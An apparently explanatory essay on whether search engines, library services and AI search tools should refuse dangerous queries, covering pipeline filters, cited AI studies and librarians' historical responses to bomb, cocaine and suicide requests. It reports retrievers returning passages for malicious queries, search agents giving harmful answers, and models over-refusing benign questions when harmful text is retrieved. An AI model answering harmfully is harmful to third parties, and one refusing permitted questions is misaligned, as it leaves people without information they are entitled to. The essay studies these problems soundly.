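# Should Search and Retrieval Systems Refuse Dangerous Queries? Evidence from Libraries, Safe-Search Filters and AI Search

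## What does it mean for a search system to refuse?

A search system finds documents relevant to a question or a few keywords. Web search engines, library catalogues and the search tools inside AI assistants all do this, and they occasionally find a document that could help someone hurt another person. Librarians, search companies and AI developers disagree about whether the search system should ever withhold such a document or leave that decision to the person or AI system that writes the answer.

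Refusal can take several forms, because a search runs through half a dozen stages and material can be lost at any of them. Readers know they have been refused when they get an error message, but they probably never find out when their best source is on the fourth page of results.

Someone who asks a search system which household products are poisonous together might be the parent of a toddler, a person who has just cleaned a bathroom and feels dizzy, a novelist, or someone who means to harm themselves or somebody else. Anthropic uses nearly the same question to illustrate how blurred the line between preventing harm and assisting it can be. The example appears in the January 2026 text of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude AI models should behave.

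### From the document to the results page

A retrieval system, or retriever, is software that takes a query and selects documents or passages without writing an answer itself. In a guide for website owners, Google divides its search into crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Site owners can block these programs, which may also be unable to access pages behind a login. During indexing, other programs analyse the text and images, group near-identical pages, pick one page to represent each group and store the resulting information in a very large database. Google does not guarantee that any page will be included.

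Serving begins when somebody types a query. The system interprets the words, looks for matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. Then it builds a results page, adding images or local listings if they seem relevant to the query.

Library search has the same basic structure, but people choose much more of the collection. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Summon Research Assistant*, a guide to an AI search tool for libraries, lists what the tool excludes: news, retracted papers, and everything from certain providers, including Elsevier and JSTOR.

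A retriever scores passages for relevance and returns the highest-scoring few without checking for danger, so it refuses queries only if someone adds that function. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (2025) tested several retrievers on malicious queries, and one of them, LLM2Vec, picked the correct passage for 61% of them. Its developers had built it on a language model with safety training, but little of that training carried over to retrieval.

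### When a language model does the searching

A generator is a language model that writes an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first adds retrieved passages to the model's input so that the answer can draw on them. Google's guidance for website owners on its AI search features describes a further step called query fan-out, in which the model writes several related queries of its own. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may then search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

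A query block stops a search from running because of what the query says. Blocking is more complicated in AI search, where the system can turn one typed question about household products into several queries that nobody typed, some about first aid and some about poisons. The designer has to decide whether to check the user's question, the system's queries, or both.

A search agent goes further: it writes a query, reads the results and may search again before it answers. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, write the agent's working material at step *t* as

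C_t = (I, x, r_<t, q_<t, D_<t)

where I is the agent's standing instructions, x the user's question, and r, q and D the reasoning, queries and documents from all earlier steps. From this the model produces either more reasoning and a new query, or the final answer. In the first case the retriever's documents join the context and the loop repeats, so an answer that took T outputs involved T − 1 searches. What the agent finds in one round shapes what it looks for in the next, and a harmless opening question can drift.

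When an AI agent runs the search, a program also receives the refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted the answers to several hundred trivia questions from a Wikipedia index and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 84% of the time on average, up from 24% with an ordinary search tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined about 3% of the time and answered from memory, correctly in 39% of cases. An empty result list worked about as well as a bare refusal code, while a warning placed above ordinary results had almost no effect. The questions were unanswerable rather than dangerous, and a model with safety training might well behave differently on dangerous ones. Still, a search tool cannot withhold information that the model can supply from memory.

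### One query, six places to stop it

A library or search company decides what to **collect** before anyone searches, so whatever it leaves out is missing for the toxicologist and the worried parent alike. Both see a normal page of results with something missing. This silent omission would achieve very little for the household products query, since the products' own labels carry many of the same warnings. A publisher can instead put a document behind a login and admit only verified readers, which is the only arrangement here that depends on knowing who is asking. *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (2026) discusses a conversational agent that would act as gatekeeper to sensitive government, medical or legal collections.

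An operator can also remove a page from the **index**, or leave it there and use a document filter, which removes particular documents from the results after the search has run. Here too, the decision usually depends on the document rather than on who is searching. Google's content policies give a short list of grounds for removing ordinary web results: child sexual abuse material, some kinds of personal information, spam, a site owner's request, and legal obligations. The list does not include dangerous instructions as such. Where it can, Google discloses a removal by showing a notice that results are missing and reporting it to Lumen, a public database. Under European data-protection law, Google also hides some pages only from searches for a person's name.

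A check on the **query** can use only its words, plus perhaps the user's location, language and device. A list of forbidden phrases would never be complete, because 15% of each day's searches are new to Google, according to its *Maximise access to information*. Systems therefore also use automated classifiers. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models runs both the user's prompt and the model's output through a set of them. A library tool can inherit such filters with settings that other companies chose. Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* describes one layer at the model's maker and another at the cloud provider, on top of the vendor's own instructions to the model. If any layer blocks the request, the user gets an error message or a flat "no", which is called open refusal. Library users encountered this in March 2025, when searches on the Tulsa race massacre failed, as Singley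 (2025) recounts in *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question*.

The query block is the most visible of these checks to the person searching, and it uses the least evidence because it runs before any documents are retrieved. It has to distinguish a cleaner who feels dizzy from a poisoner using only the query, which may be about ten words long.

At the **ranking** stage, the system has candidate documents and can, at least in principle, distinguish a poison centre's advice from a harmful page. It can then rank the harmful page lower. According to Google's slides on mental health, its ranking algorithms class harmful sites as low quality and return them lower in the results. The user sees nothing unusual, and a determined user can still reach the demoted page by scrolling.

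On the **results page**, a search system can take gentler measures, such as placing a warning above the results or in front of a link. It can also refer the asker to help. Google shows hotlines for certain queries, including some about poisoning, in countries where it has partner services. Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010) traces the idea to an email from a mother who had struggled to find the poison control number. Referral withholds nothing by itself, and the number is more useful than any document to the person feeling dizzy.

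Google also applies different standards to different parts of the results page. Its policies bar panels, suggestions and other search features from showing content that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, but they don't bar that content from the plain list of links. Google's reason is that people may see featured items as more credible. A page on toxic combinations could therefore stay in the list of links but be removed from the box at the top.

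Safe-search filtering, which hides sexual, violent or otherwise restricted results, is the closest everyday search comes to sorting people by status. Google uses the strictest SafeSearch setting by default when its systems indicate that a user may be under 18, and schools and parents can lock that setting. Google mostly estimates users' ages rather than verifying them. The filter wouldn't affect the household query anyway, because nothing about it is explicit.

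The last stage is the **written answer**, where the generator can use the whole conversation, including any reason the asker has given. It usually can't check that reason, a limit acknowledged in Anthropic's constitution. The generator can refuse, give only the safety advice, or ask a question in return. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved passages can also make a model refuse a benign question. The toddler's parent could be refused for this reason without having typed anything alarming.

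Each of these checks can overblock, withholding what the system should have shown, or underblock, showing what it should have withheld. Google's *Fix problems with SafeSearch* says that no filter is fully accurate. It adds that SafeSearch is not meant to hide explicit material of real educational or scientific value, so the filter has to identify value as well as nudity.

A stricter check usually catches more of the queries it should refuse, but also wrongly refuses more of the others. Chandradevan and colleagues show this, again with unanswerable questions in place of dangerous ones. They tuned a lightweight detector to wrongly refuse no more than 5% of answerable questions in calibration. With one of the Qwen3 models, it caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in another. A strict language-model judge caught 61% and 71%, but wrongly refused 28% and 36% of the answerable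 ones.

### What a librarian would do with the same question

Librarians use a conversation called the reference interview to work out what a reader needs, which may differ from what the reader types or says. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) gives the classic account, drawing on long taped interviews with librarians in specialist collections.

Taylor describes a need passing through four levels. It starts as a *visceral* need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. It becomes a *conscious* need, a rambling description in the head, and then a *formalized* need, a clear statement of what the person is unsure about. Finally, the person rewords it to suit what they think the library's files can deliver. Taylor calls this the *compromised* need, and the person brings it to the librarian, whose skill lies in working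 backwards from it.

A search query is a compromised need in this sense. A cleaner who feels dizzy and doesn't know whether to call someone may type only "which household products are poisonous together", and a novelist may type the same words. A query block acts only on those words, so it can't tell the two people apart.

To find out what a reader's question left out, Taylor's librarians asked about five things: the subject, the reader's purpose, the reader's background, how the question fits the way the files are organised, and what sort of answer the reader would accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. In one of his examples, a reader who asked whether a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. One librarian recommended being "eternally suspicious" of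 how a question was worded. The librarians used the reader's reason for asking to improve the search.

Software rarely does anything like a reference interview. The AI research assistant at Bond University's library doesn't take follow-up questions, so readers must fit everything into one question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that general-purpose models recognise ambiguous questions but seldom ask for clarification. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a "clarify-first" instruction, under which a model asks one question when the user's intent is unclear and determines whether it should answer, refuse or redirect. A reference interview uses such questions to find the right document, but here the question screens the reader. Taylor's librarians often knew their readers personally, while a chatbot has only the user's reply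 to go on, and a would-be poisoner can falsely claim to be the parent of a toddler.

### Four answers

Some people think retrieval should never refuse. Illinois Tech's *When AI Shadowbans Research*, a university library's post about blocked searches, makes a related argument for the freedom to research controversial topics. Others want retrieval to refuse as a generator does. Zhan and colleagues' SafeSearch, a training method unrelated to Google's filter, takes a step in that direction by penalising agents for unsafe queries. The team developed it after finding that agents gave harmful answers more often than the models they were built on. A third view is that only the generator should refuse, while the list of documents stays open. Google's policies make roughly this distinction between search features and plain links. Others prefer graded measures short of refusal, such as ranking a dangerous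 page lower or placing a warning or helpline number above it, so that people can still find the page.

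## What did librarians do when strangers asked for dangerous information?

Taylor's librarians asked readers why they wanted something because knowing the reason helped them find it. Robert Hauptman wanted to know how librarians would respond to an alarming request. In 1976, while a library school student, he went to thirteen libraries, tried to seem like a person of questionable character, and asked for help with explosives. Library researchers call this an unobtrusive test, in which someone poses as an ordinary reader and records how the staff respond.

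Bunge's *Ethics and the Reference Librarian* calls this study perhaps the best-known example of a conflict between a librarian's duty to a reader and the duty to everyone else. The study was very small, and later writers tend to leave out the details needed to interpret it.

### The bomb request

Hauptman visited six public and seven academic libraries, following a script that Rootes (2003) describes in *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach*. Hauptman first made sure that he was speaking to the reference librarian. He then asked for information on making a small explosive, including the chemical properties of one particular substance, and finally asked whether it could blow up a suburban house. A chemistry student might ask about the substance, but there are fewer innocent reasons to ask about the house, such as research for a thriller.

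Most of the librarians seem to have helped Hauptman. His *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991) introduced a journal issue on library ethics in which the medical librarian M. Sandra Wood wrote that the librarians he asked provided the information. *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts* (Holt, 2003), a column in North Carolina's library journal, describes the help as "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)". Neither Wood nor Holt says how many librarians helped or declined, or mentions any librarian's grounds for declining. Wood's statement might therefore mean that all thirteen provided the information, or only that most did.

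Even thirteen out of thirteen would leave a lot of doubt. If one librarian in five would refuse such a request, a researcher who visited thirteen libraries at random would still meet no refusals about one time in eighteen (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Hauptman was also the only questioner, so if he was a poor actor, the librarians may have seen a nervous student instead of a suspicious stranger.

The request has also changed in the retelling. *Making assumptions about patrons* (2009), a library student's blog post, quotes a 2004 textbook by Rubin in which Hauptman asks about a car bomb. In the quoted passage, Rubin doesn't mention the house or give the result, and writes only that Hauptman asked whether librarians would provide the information.

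Hauptman concluded that librarians should give more weight to public safety, but other librarians disputed this. He said almost nothing had been published on library ethics before his experiment. That may explain why people still cite it, even though it consisted of thirteen conversations in the 1970s.

### Cocaine, suicide and pictures of corpses

Robert Dowd repeated the exercise with a reader who wanted to know how to prepare cocaine for smoking, and reported how librarians responded in a 1989 article in *The Reference Librarian*. Ball and Oppenheim (2005) write in *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* that the responses varied, but nobody refused categorically. They don't say how many libraries Dowd tested or how many librarians found anything useful.

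"Varied" could describe differences in effort without any refusals. One librarian might spend twenty minutes tracking down a chapter while another just points to the medical shelves. Cocaine also differs from a bomb in that the person most at risk is the one asking, so a librarian could help Dowd and turn Hauptman away without being inconsistent.

For the third test, *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues (2001) sent researchers posing as readers into Slovenian public libraries to ask for material on suicide and necrophilia, and for pictures of corpses. They assessed what the librarians said, how they behaved, and the quality of the material they produced, which is better than recording only whether somebody helped. According to Ball and Oppenheim, the librarians weren't shocked and didn't appear to notice that they faced an ethical dilemma. Južnič and colleagues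 concluded that the issue was the quality of reference service, not ethical difficulty.

The three Slovenian topics are not equally dangerous. Pictures of corpses may be distasteful, but they probably wouldn't help anyone cause an injury, so a librarian's calm response to that request is weak evidence of how librarians handle requests about bombs. The suicide request is dangerous, and Wood suggests that a librarian with a distraught reader should probably provide the information but might also contact the institution's social services. A test that recorded only whether the reader got a book would miss any contact with social services.

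None of the three tests covered extremist literature or questions sent by online chat. For *Ethical Issues in Reference*, Luo searched for earlier work on ethics at the reference desk, found two book chapters, and concluded that there had been little empirical research on how reference librarians recognise and resolve dilemmas. Discussion exercises are easier to find. *Ethical dilemmas for librarians and other information workers*, from the German database Edili, has 27 cases, including one on bomb-making instructions and one in which the head of a clinic asks a library to remove its books on suicide. The cases set out possible responses and their drawbacks, but they don't record what librarians did.

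### Unwilling or unable?

A reader leaves with dangerous information only if the librarian is willing to look for it and also manages to find it. Let w be the share of librarians who are willing, and c the share of willing librarians who find the right thing. The share of readers who get what they asked for is then

h = w × c

If eight readers out of thirteen get a correct answer, the other five may have asked librarians who were willing to help but knew too little chemistry, or librarians who could have found the answer but didn't want to. Holt's remark about ineffective help suggests that c was below 1 in Hauptman's experiment, but not how far below.

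The best-known estimate of c for harmless questions comes from a 1986 study by Peter Hernon and Charles McClure, reviewed in Tewell (2010), *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. Hernon and McClure trained graduate students to pose as readers at 26 American public and academic libraries and ask fifteen factual or bibliographic questions at each. All the questions could be answered from government publications that the libraries should have held. Staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Hernon and McClure combined this result with earlier studies, in which accuracy ranged from 50% upwards, and proposed a "55 percent rule" for reference questions of this kind.

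If librarians treated Hauptman's questions like any others, then under the rule about seven of the thirteen libraries would have answered correctly. The other six or so would have given him wrong information or none, even with no ethical objection to his questions.

In Hernon and McClure's study, staff gave incorrect data in answer to 96 of the 390 harmless questions. In another 30 cases they said they didn't know and made no referral, and in 23 they wrongly said that the library didn't own a suitable source. A tester with a dangerous question could easily mistake either of these last two responses for a polite refusal, and together they made up 53 of the 390 answers, or about one in seven. At that rate, one would expect about two in thirteen visits by chance. The opposite mistake is also possible. A librarian who disliked Hauptman's question could have said that the library had nothing on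 the subject, and he might well have believed it.

There are good reasons not to treat 55% as a constant. Andrew Hubbertz pointed out in 2005 that researchers who use covert tests tend to drop questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one gets right, which pushes the results towards the middle. *Alternatives to Deception*, a blog post by a Princeton reference librarian who never completely trusted the figure, describes his critique and a study by Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske of 419 genuine questions in the University of Maryland's chat transcripts. Staff answered 91.72% correctly, but about 41% of the questions concerned the library's own policies and procedures, which staff ought to know. *Assessment of Student Learning from Reference Service* (Gremmels and Lehmann, 2007) cites a further challenge to the figure, by John Richardson, who put accuracy at 90% when he counted cases in which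 the librarian recommended a source or a strategy.

The kind of question makes a large difference. Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, collected paired questionnaires from librarians and users on 257 real enquiries at five Californian academic libraries. Only 11.3% of the questions asked for a specific fact. Most were requests for material on a subject or for help with using the library. Of the users who made these requests, 95.9% said they had found at least some of what they needed, and 62.6% said they had found all of it.

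Hauptman made both kinds of request. He asked for general material on explosives, which is a subject query, and a willing librarian would probably have found him something. He also asked whether a given quantity would destroy a house, which is a factual question with a right answer, so the 55% figure is a better guide there. From the combined evidence, I estimate that if every librarian was willing, somewhere between half and nearly all of them would have given him something relevant, and fewer would have given him everything he asked for.

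A comparison question would have settled much of this. The same person could have asked the same libraries a harmless chemical question of equal difficulty. The success rate on that question would estimate c, and dividing the success rate on the dangerous question by that estimate would give a rough figure for w. A well-dressed, relaxed second questioner could also have asked about the bomb, to test whether a suspicious manner made any difference. The accounts of Hauptman's, Dowd's and the Slovenian tests mention no such comparisons.

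Academic libraries may also turn strangers away because they aren't members, whatever they ask. Wood describes medical libraries whose policies restrict or deny reference help to people from outside the institution. Seven of Hauptman's thirteen libraries were academic, so a refusal at one of them would be weak evidence that the librarian objected to the question, unless Hauptman also recorded the reason.

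Haste could also explain why librarians didn't question him more closely. The staff in Hernon and McClure's study spent three to five minutes on the average question, including the interview and the search. Bunge quotes Samuel Rothstein's description of librarians serving anonymous people quickly and in full public view, and adds that they cope by cutting the reference interview short. A librarian who never asks what the explosive is for may believe strongly in the reader's privacy, or may just be too busy to ask.

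### What librarians say they would do

Surveys avoid the problem of competence because respondents don't have to find anything. Ball and Oppenheim's questionnaire, sent out in 2003, drew replies from 100 practising librarians and 114 library students in the UK. They were asked whether they agreed that withholding a book is sometimes permissible, for example when a violent-looking person asks for a book on fighting techniques and hints at using them on someone. Among the librarians, 76% disagreed and 12% favoured withholding it. The students were slightly more cautious, with about 66% against withholding and 20% in favour.

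These answers fit what Hauptman and the Slovenian researchers observed. But Ball and Oppenheim had doubts about their respondents' honesty because of a different survey item. Only 6% of librarians approved of giving some patrons special treatment, yet one respondent wrote that they couldn't believe there was a librarian anywhere who didn't speed up friends' requests or wipe relatives' fines. If people make themselves look better in their answers about fines, they may do the same in their answers about a frightening man at the desk.

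The librarians' views on access were also less uniform than the 76% suggests. Internet filters had the support of 48%, although their professional body opposed filtering. Since 76% and 48% add up to more than the whole sample, some librarians must have favoured filters and also objected to withholding the fighting book. They may have been thinking of children and pornography when they answered the question on filters, but it seems that a librarian can object to refusing a reader in person and still accept software that blocks material on the library's behalf. A majority, 55%, also thought that a library should give the police a borrower's details after a book turned up at the scene of a minor crime, so some librarians who opposed refusing a reader would not have protected that reader's identity afterwards.

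Luo asked more broadly what ethical problems reference librarians run into. She received 212 valid responses from people on three American professional email lists. The most common problems involved copyright, or confidentiality and privacy. Respondents described readers who wanted to copy whole textbooks or who asked for private information about other people. Her other categories were censorship, unequal access and conflicts of interest. She had no separate category for requests for help with violence.

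This is weak evidence that such requests are rare. Luo had no list of all reference librarians to sample from, and 80% of her respondents worked in academic libraries. About 17% worked in public libraries, which serve anyone who walks in. Luo also asked librarians to report their dilemmas, so her survey would miss requests that they didn't see as dilemmas. The Slovenian librarians, for example, apparently dealt with a request about suicide without seeing a dilemma in it.

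Most of her respondents said they consult a supervisor or a colleague when they notice a problem. About 64% were moderately or very familiar with the American Library Association's code of ethics, but only around a quarter used it to handle ethical problems. A covert tester who talks to one librarian for five minutes could miss the consultation, especially if it happens after the tester has left.

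### Is it fair to deceive the staff?

The Princeton librarian came to object to covert testing after a chat session one Sunday evening. A library school student from another university had posed as a reader for a class assignment. The librarian grew suspicious and replied that the service was for Princeton's own faculty and students or for questions about its collections. The student then admitted the pretence and explained how the service could improve. If the student had asked about explosives, a researcher might have recorded the librarian's reply as a refusal on ethical grounds.

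In the posts that followed, the librarian argued that testers use staff as means to their own ends. Librarians agree to help people who really need information, and they haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. The tests also take time from genuine readers. A fake bomb request arguably does more harm than a fake trivia question, because the librarian may go home wondering whether to call the police.

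A commenter, Steven Chabot, replied that covert testing is a generally accepted method and asked how librarians could improve their accuracy without measuring it. The argument for secrecy is that people behave differently when they know someone is assessing them. In *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*, Weech and Goldhor (1982) compared open and covert testing and found a statistically significant difference in results.

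The Princeton librarian answered that researchers can study the service honestly by shadowing librarians, interviewing them or reading their chat transcripts. Susan Moysa's library combined self-assessment with open observation, and she noted that staff tend to get used to an observer. Bruce Jensen opposed fake questions in chat, where plenty of transcripts exist, but accepted them at the desk as necessary for seeing the service from the user's side.

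Methods that avoid deception seem good enough for measuring everyday accuracy, but Chabot's side has a stronger case on dangerous requests. An observer might sit beside a reference desk for months without hearing one, and a librarian who is being watched is unlikely to treat a would-be bomber as usual. Transcripts are the most promising way around these problems, because a researcher could search a large archive for alarming questions from real strangers without deceiving anyone.

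Testers now face risks too. Holt, writing two years after the September 11 attacks, thought Hauptman might have had to explain himself to federal agents if he had tried his experiment then.

Neither the tests nor the surveys measured whether helping led to harm. The covert tests couldn't, because the dangerous reader was always a researcher playing the part. To find out, someone would have to trace what real readers did after they left the library, using records that librarians try to keep private. By Holt's count, 49 American states gave that privacy some legal protection in 2003.

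## Should a librarian judge what a reader means to do?

Hauptman thought the librarians who helped him look for information on building a bomb had behaved badly. Many librarians think those librarians did their job. This position is usually called library neutrality, the view that librarians should supply what a reader asks for without judging the reader's purpose or the material's viewpoint, and let the reader decide what to do with it.

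Much of the confusion about neutrality comes from treating a reader's purpose and a book's viewpoint as the same thing. A librarian can refuse to help a bomber and still stock books whose views she detests.

### The librarian who vanishes

D. J. Foskett, a British librarian and information scientist, made an influential case for neutrality in a 1962 speech called *The Creed of a Librarian: No Politics, No Religion, No Morals*. In the speech, which the newsletter HxLibraries quotes at length, Foskett said that a librarian answering a question "ought virtually to vanish as an individual person" and become the reader's alter ego, taking on that reader's politics, religion and morals until the next reader arrives.

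Foskett's argument is less cold than its title suggests. He wanted librarians to hold strong convictions in private, because he doubted that someone who cared about nothing could sympathise with a reader who cared a great deal. He also thought librarians needed to know their readers well. McMenemy (2023), in *Ethics And Values-Driven Advocacy and Libraries*, interprets the speech as a case for neutrality based on empathy rather than indifference. On this reading, a librarian who doesn't judge is better able to show readers ideas that challenge their own.

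In the United States, the American Library Association has put similar ideas into policy. LaRue (2018), in *Are libraries neutral?*, traces the Association's Library Bill of Rights to Des Moines, Iowa, where residents protested in 1938 against the library having Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The library's director drafted a statement defending people's right to read offensive material, and the Association approved it for the whole country a year later. Under Article V, libraries should not deny or limit anyone's right to use them because of origin, age, background or views, but the article does not mention what the person plans to do with the information.

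The Association also has a Code of Ethics, published on its *Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)* page. Librarians who follow it give "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests" and resist censorship. Under the seventh principle, they also keep their personal beliefs from interfering with access. American Libraries' *ALA Adopts New Code of Ethics Principle* reports that a ninth principle, on racial and social justice, passed unanimously in 2021.

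These documents strongly favour helping, but they don't settle what to do about Hauptman. The Association describes the Code's principles as a framework that cannot dictate conduct in particular situations. A librarian can also respond courteously to a request without supplying what was requested. *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice* notes that the word "neutrality" appears in neither the Code nor the Bill.

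### Protecting readers from themselves

Some older writing on library ethics assumed that librarians should shield readers from information that would hurt them, such as material on suicide or crib notes that would spoil a teacher's lesson. Bunge calls this paternalism and thinks it is a poor basis for ethical decisions. Readers know things about their own situation that the librarian doesn't, and they can usually tell when they have found what they need. Paternalism also denies them the freedom to run their own lives. Dorothy Broderick, whom Bunge quotes, classed librarians who make such judgements as censors. She worried more about decisions people make in ignorance than about informed ones.

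Bunge sees the librarian and the reader as unequal, because the librarian knows far more about finding information and the reader usually has more at stake. He therefore borrows the idea of a fiduciary relationship from Michael Bayles's *Professional Ethics* (1981). In such a relationship, the stronger party has special duties because the weaker one has to trust them. The librarian judges sources and how to search them, but leaves values, goals and what to do with the answer to the reader. For example, a librarian may tell a reader that a medical book is out of date, but may not decide that the reader would be happier without the information.

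This is a good argument when the reader is the person at risk, as with the cleaner who feels dizzy or the man in Dowd's test who wanted to smoke cocaine. It is a much weaker defence of the librarians who helped Hauptman, because a reader's right to run his own life doesn't include a right to kill the people in the suburban house. Suicide is a harder case. The reader bears the risk, but a person in crisis may lack, at least temporarily, the competence that the argument relies on.

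### Neutrality as an excuse

Hauptman objected to more than the danger of the information. Bunge reports that he accused the librarians of failing to make any ethical judgement of their own and of hiding behind a professional rule they hadn't thought about. *Librarians and ethical neutrality*, a later article on Foskett's creed, describes a similar criticism, that Foskett put neutrality above responsibility to society.

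Bunge thinks Hauptman was wrong to frame the conflict as one between professional and personal ethics. A librarian might have a religious objection to birth control, but Bunge is sure that a reader who asks about it should still get help. If conscience alone could justify refusing a bomber, it could also justify refusing that reader. Bunge sees the real conflict as one between what a librarian owes the reader and what everyone owes third parties. Democratic societies protect people from injury by others, and librarians have special duties to readers only because those duties serve such a society. The risk to a potential victim therefore gives the librarian a reason to refuse, whatever the librarian's personal beliefs.

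In practice, Bunge and Hauptman are closer than this suggests. Bunge allows a librarian to refuse when she has "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the reader intends something illegal or injurious, but not when she has only a vague suspicion or sees that misuse is possible. Hauptman argued in a 1988 book that the duty not to contribute to injury should have stopped the librarians in his experiment. Both accept that a threatened injury can outweigh a reader's claim to be helped, but they differ over how much the librarian has to know before refusing. Hauptman asked the librarians whether his explosive could destroy a house, but he doesn't seem to have said he would use it on one.

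Bunge's test has its own weakness, the word "illegal", which would let a librarian refuse a reader who openly wants to grow cannabis for personal use, or one who wants an abortion where the law forbids it. He partly corrects for this by asking librarians to consider how serious the harm would be and what would be lost by refusing. He also suggests asking, as Bayles does, which rule a reasonable person with liberal values would rather live under. Bunge thinks such a person wouldn't want libraries to restrict information just because somebody might misuse it, but wouldn't want librarians to knowingly assist violence either.

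### The activists of 1970

Hauptman was writing during a wider dispute about what librarians owe society. *Neutrality and Its Discontents* (Wenzler, 2019) describes how members of the American Library Association who opposed racial segregation and the Vietnam War formed a Social Responsibilities Round Table. In 1970 the group published a report that contrasted two ideas of a librarian's duty. Traditionally, librarians keep facts on both sides of a question and wait for people to ask for them. Under the activist idea, they also take responsibility for "non-library problems that relate to the social welfare of our society".

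David Berninghausen, who directed a library school in Minnesota, answered in 1972 that a library could follow the Library Bill of Rights or be an advocate, but not both. He had been in political fights himself, opposing loyalty oaths for librarians in the 1950s. He thought librarians could campaign for anything they liked as citizens but should stay impartial at the desk.

Most of the librarians who replied to Berninghausen in *Library Journal* disagreed with him. They said they could, for example, campaign against nuclear weapons without hiding the other side's books. Wenzler agrees that Berninghausen caricatured his opponents as irrational, but thinks he identified a real dilemma. Most people believe that someone who could prevent an injustice and doesn't is partly to blame for it. Most also believe that a person in authority shouldn't impose her morals on others. These beliefs conflict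 when a reader asks a librarian for a book that the librarian thinks will do harm.

Rosemary Du Mont made a different objection in the 1991 journal issue that Hauptman edited. She wrote that the activists had never produced a generally accepted moral principle obliging librarians to work for social change, and had not said which problems a library should take on or how to measure its success. These gaps are a serious problem for a library that hopes to reduce poverty, but they matter less to a librarian facing a would-be bomber, because the librarian doesn't need a theory of social welfare to know that blowing up a house with people in it is wrong.

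### Neutral about what?

Later critics have gone further than the activists of 1970 and argued that neutrality is itself a way of taking sides. Wenzler quotes Desmond Tutu's remark that a mouse with an elephant sitting on its tail will not appreciate a bystander's neutrality. Stacie Williams, in a passage reproduced by the Seattle Review of Books (2017), says that neutrality shifts the responsibility for moral judgement from the librarian to the reader. In her example, a neutral librarian would not challenge a reader who wants romance novels but none by Mexican authors. Defenders of neutrality could largely accept her description, since they think that responsibility belongs to the reader.

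In February 2018 the Association held a public debate on whether libraries are neutral. LaRue, who then ran its Office for Intellectual Freedom, spoke first in favour. He defined neutrality as not denying people service or silencing them because of their background or beliefs. A librarian had asked him whether she had to give out a hate group's contact details, and he had said yes. He had also advised a library director to let a local group show a film claiming that vaccines cause autism, though the director feared people could die as a result. But LaRue suggested that the director could invite doctors to speak and put accurate articles in the meeting room.

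LaRue doesn't think libraries have to buy everything. A group of Holocaust deniers had complained to his office that Amazon no longer sold some popular books denying the Holocaust. LaRue told his audience that libraries have no obligation to buy such books unless they collect historical works. He said that collections change with local demand, what librarians know has been published, and the consensus of the field.

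Chris Bourg, the director of libraries at MIT, argued against him. In the edited remarks that American Libraries published as *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018), she cited a 2016 survey in which 51% of people favoured removing a book by a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States, 35% a book arguing that black people are inferior, and 17% books by a gay man. She said a library must either have such a book or not, so it always sides with somebody. Emily Drabinski, a librarian at Long Island University, added that shelves and budgets are finite, so a library that buys 45 copies of a bestseller about the White House has less to spend on books by black poets.

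An essay on the website LLRX sensibly argues that the speakers were answering different questions. LaRue was talking about whether libraries discriminate between readers, and Bourg about whether a library can be a neutral institution in an unequal society, so both could be right. The essay recommends asking each time what the library is supposed to be neutral about.

That is good advice for dangerous requests, because the 2018 debate was mostly about viewpoints. The speakers argued over which books, films and groups should get limited space, a question that would remain even if every reader were harmless. School Library Journal's *Free Speech Debate Erupts with ALA's Inclusion of Hate Groups* describes how librarians fought that same year over new wording that treated hate groups like other organisations that want to use library meeting rooms. Whether to help a likely criminal is a different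 question, because it depends on what one reader intends and would arise even if space were unlimited.

People's positions on these two disputes don't have to match. LaRue would give every viewpoint access, but makes an exception for speech that creates "imminent and immediate physical danger". A critic who wants racist books off the shelves could still answer every question about explosives without asking why.

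Wenzler's own defence of neutrality applies to only one of the disputes. He draws on the philosophers Ronald Dworkin, John Rawls and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that a liberal state should not favour one idea of the good life over another. He concludes that librarians who work for the state shouldn't either. In his examples, an anti-socialist librarian should give a hotel doorman the copy of *Das Kapital* he asks for, and a devout Christian librarian should give a confused gay teenager the survival guide he asks for. But Rawls protects only people who don't use force or intimidation to impose their beliefs, so the argument doesn't cover someone planning to bomb a house.

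Wenzler's third reader is a father who suspects that his son is gay and wants a book on preventing homosexuality. The librarian knows that the therapy it recommends is pseudoscience and fears that the boy will suffer. Here a viewpoint leads fairly directly to the injury of someone other than the reader, as with the vaccine film. If any threat to a third party justified refusal, librarians could withhold much of the material on politics and religion, so defenders of refusal need to explain why a bomb is different. They could say that the bomber intends to injure people, whereas the father is trying to help his son, even if he does it badly.

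### What would a virtuous librarian do?

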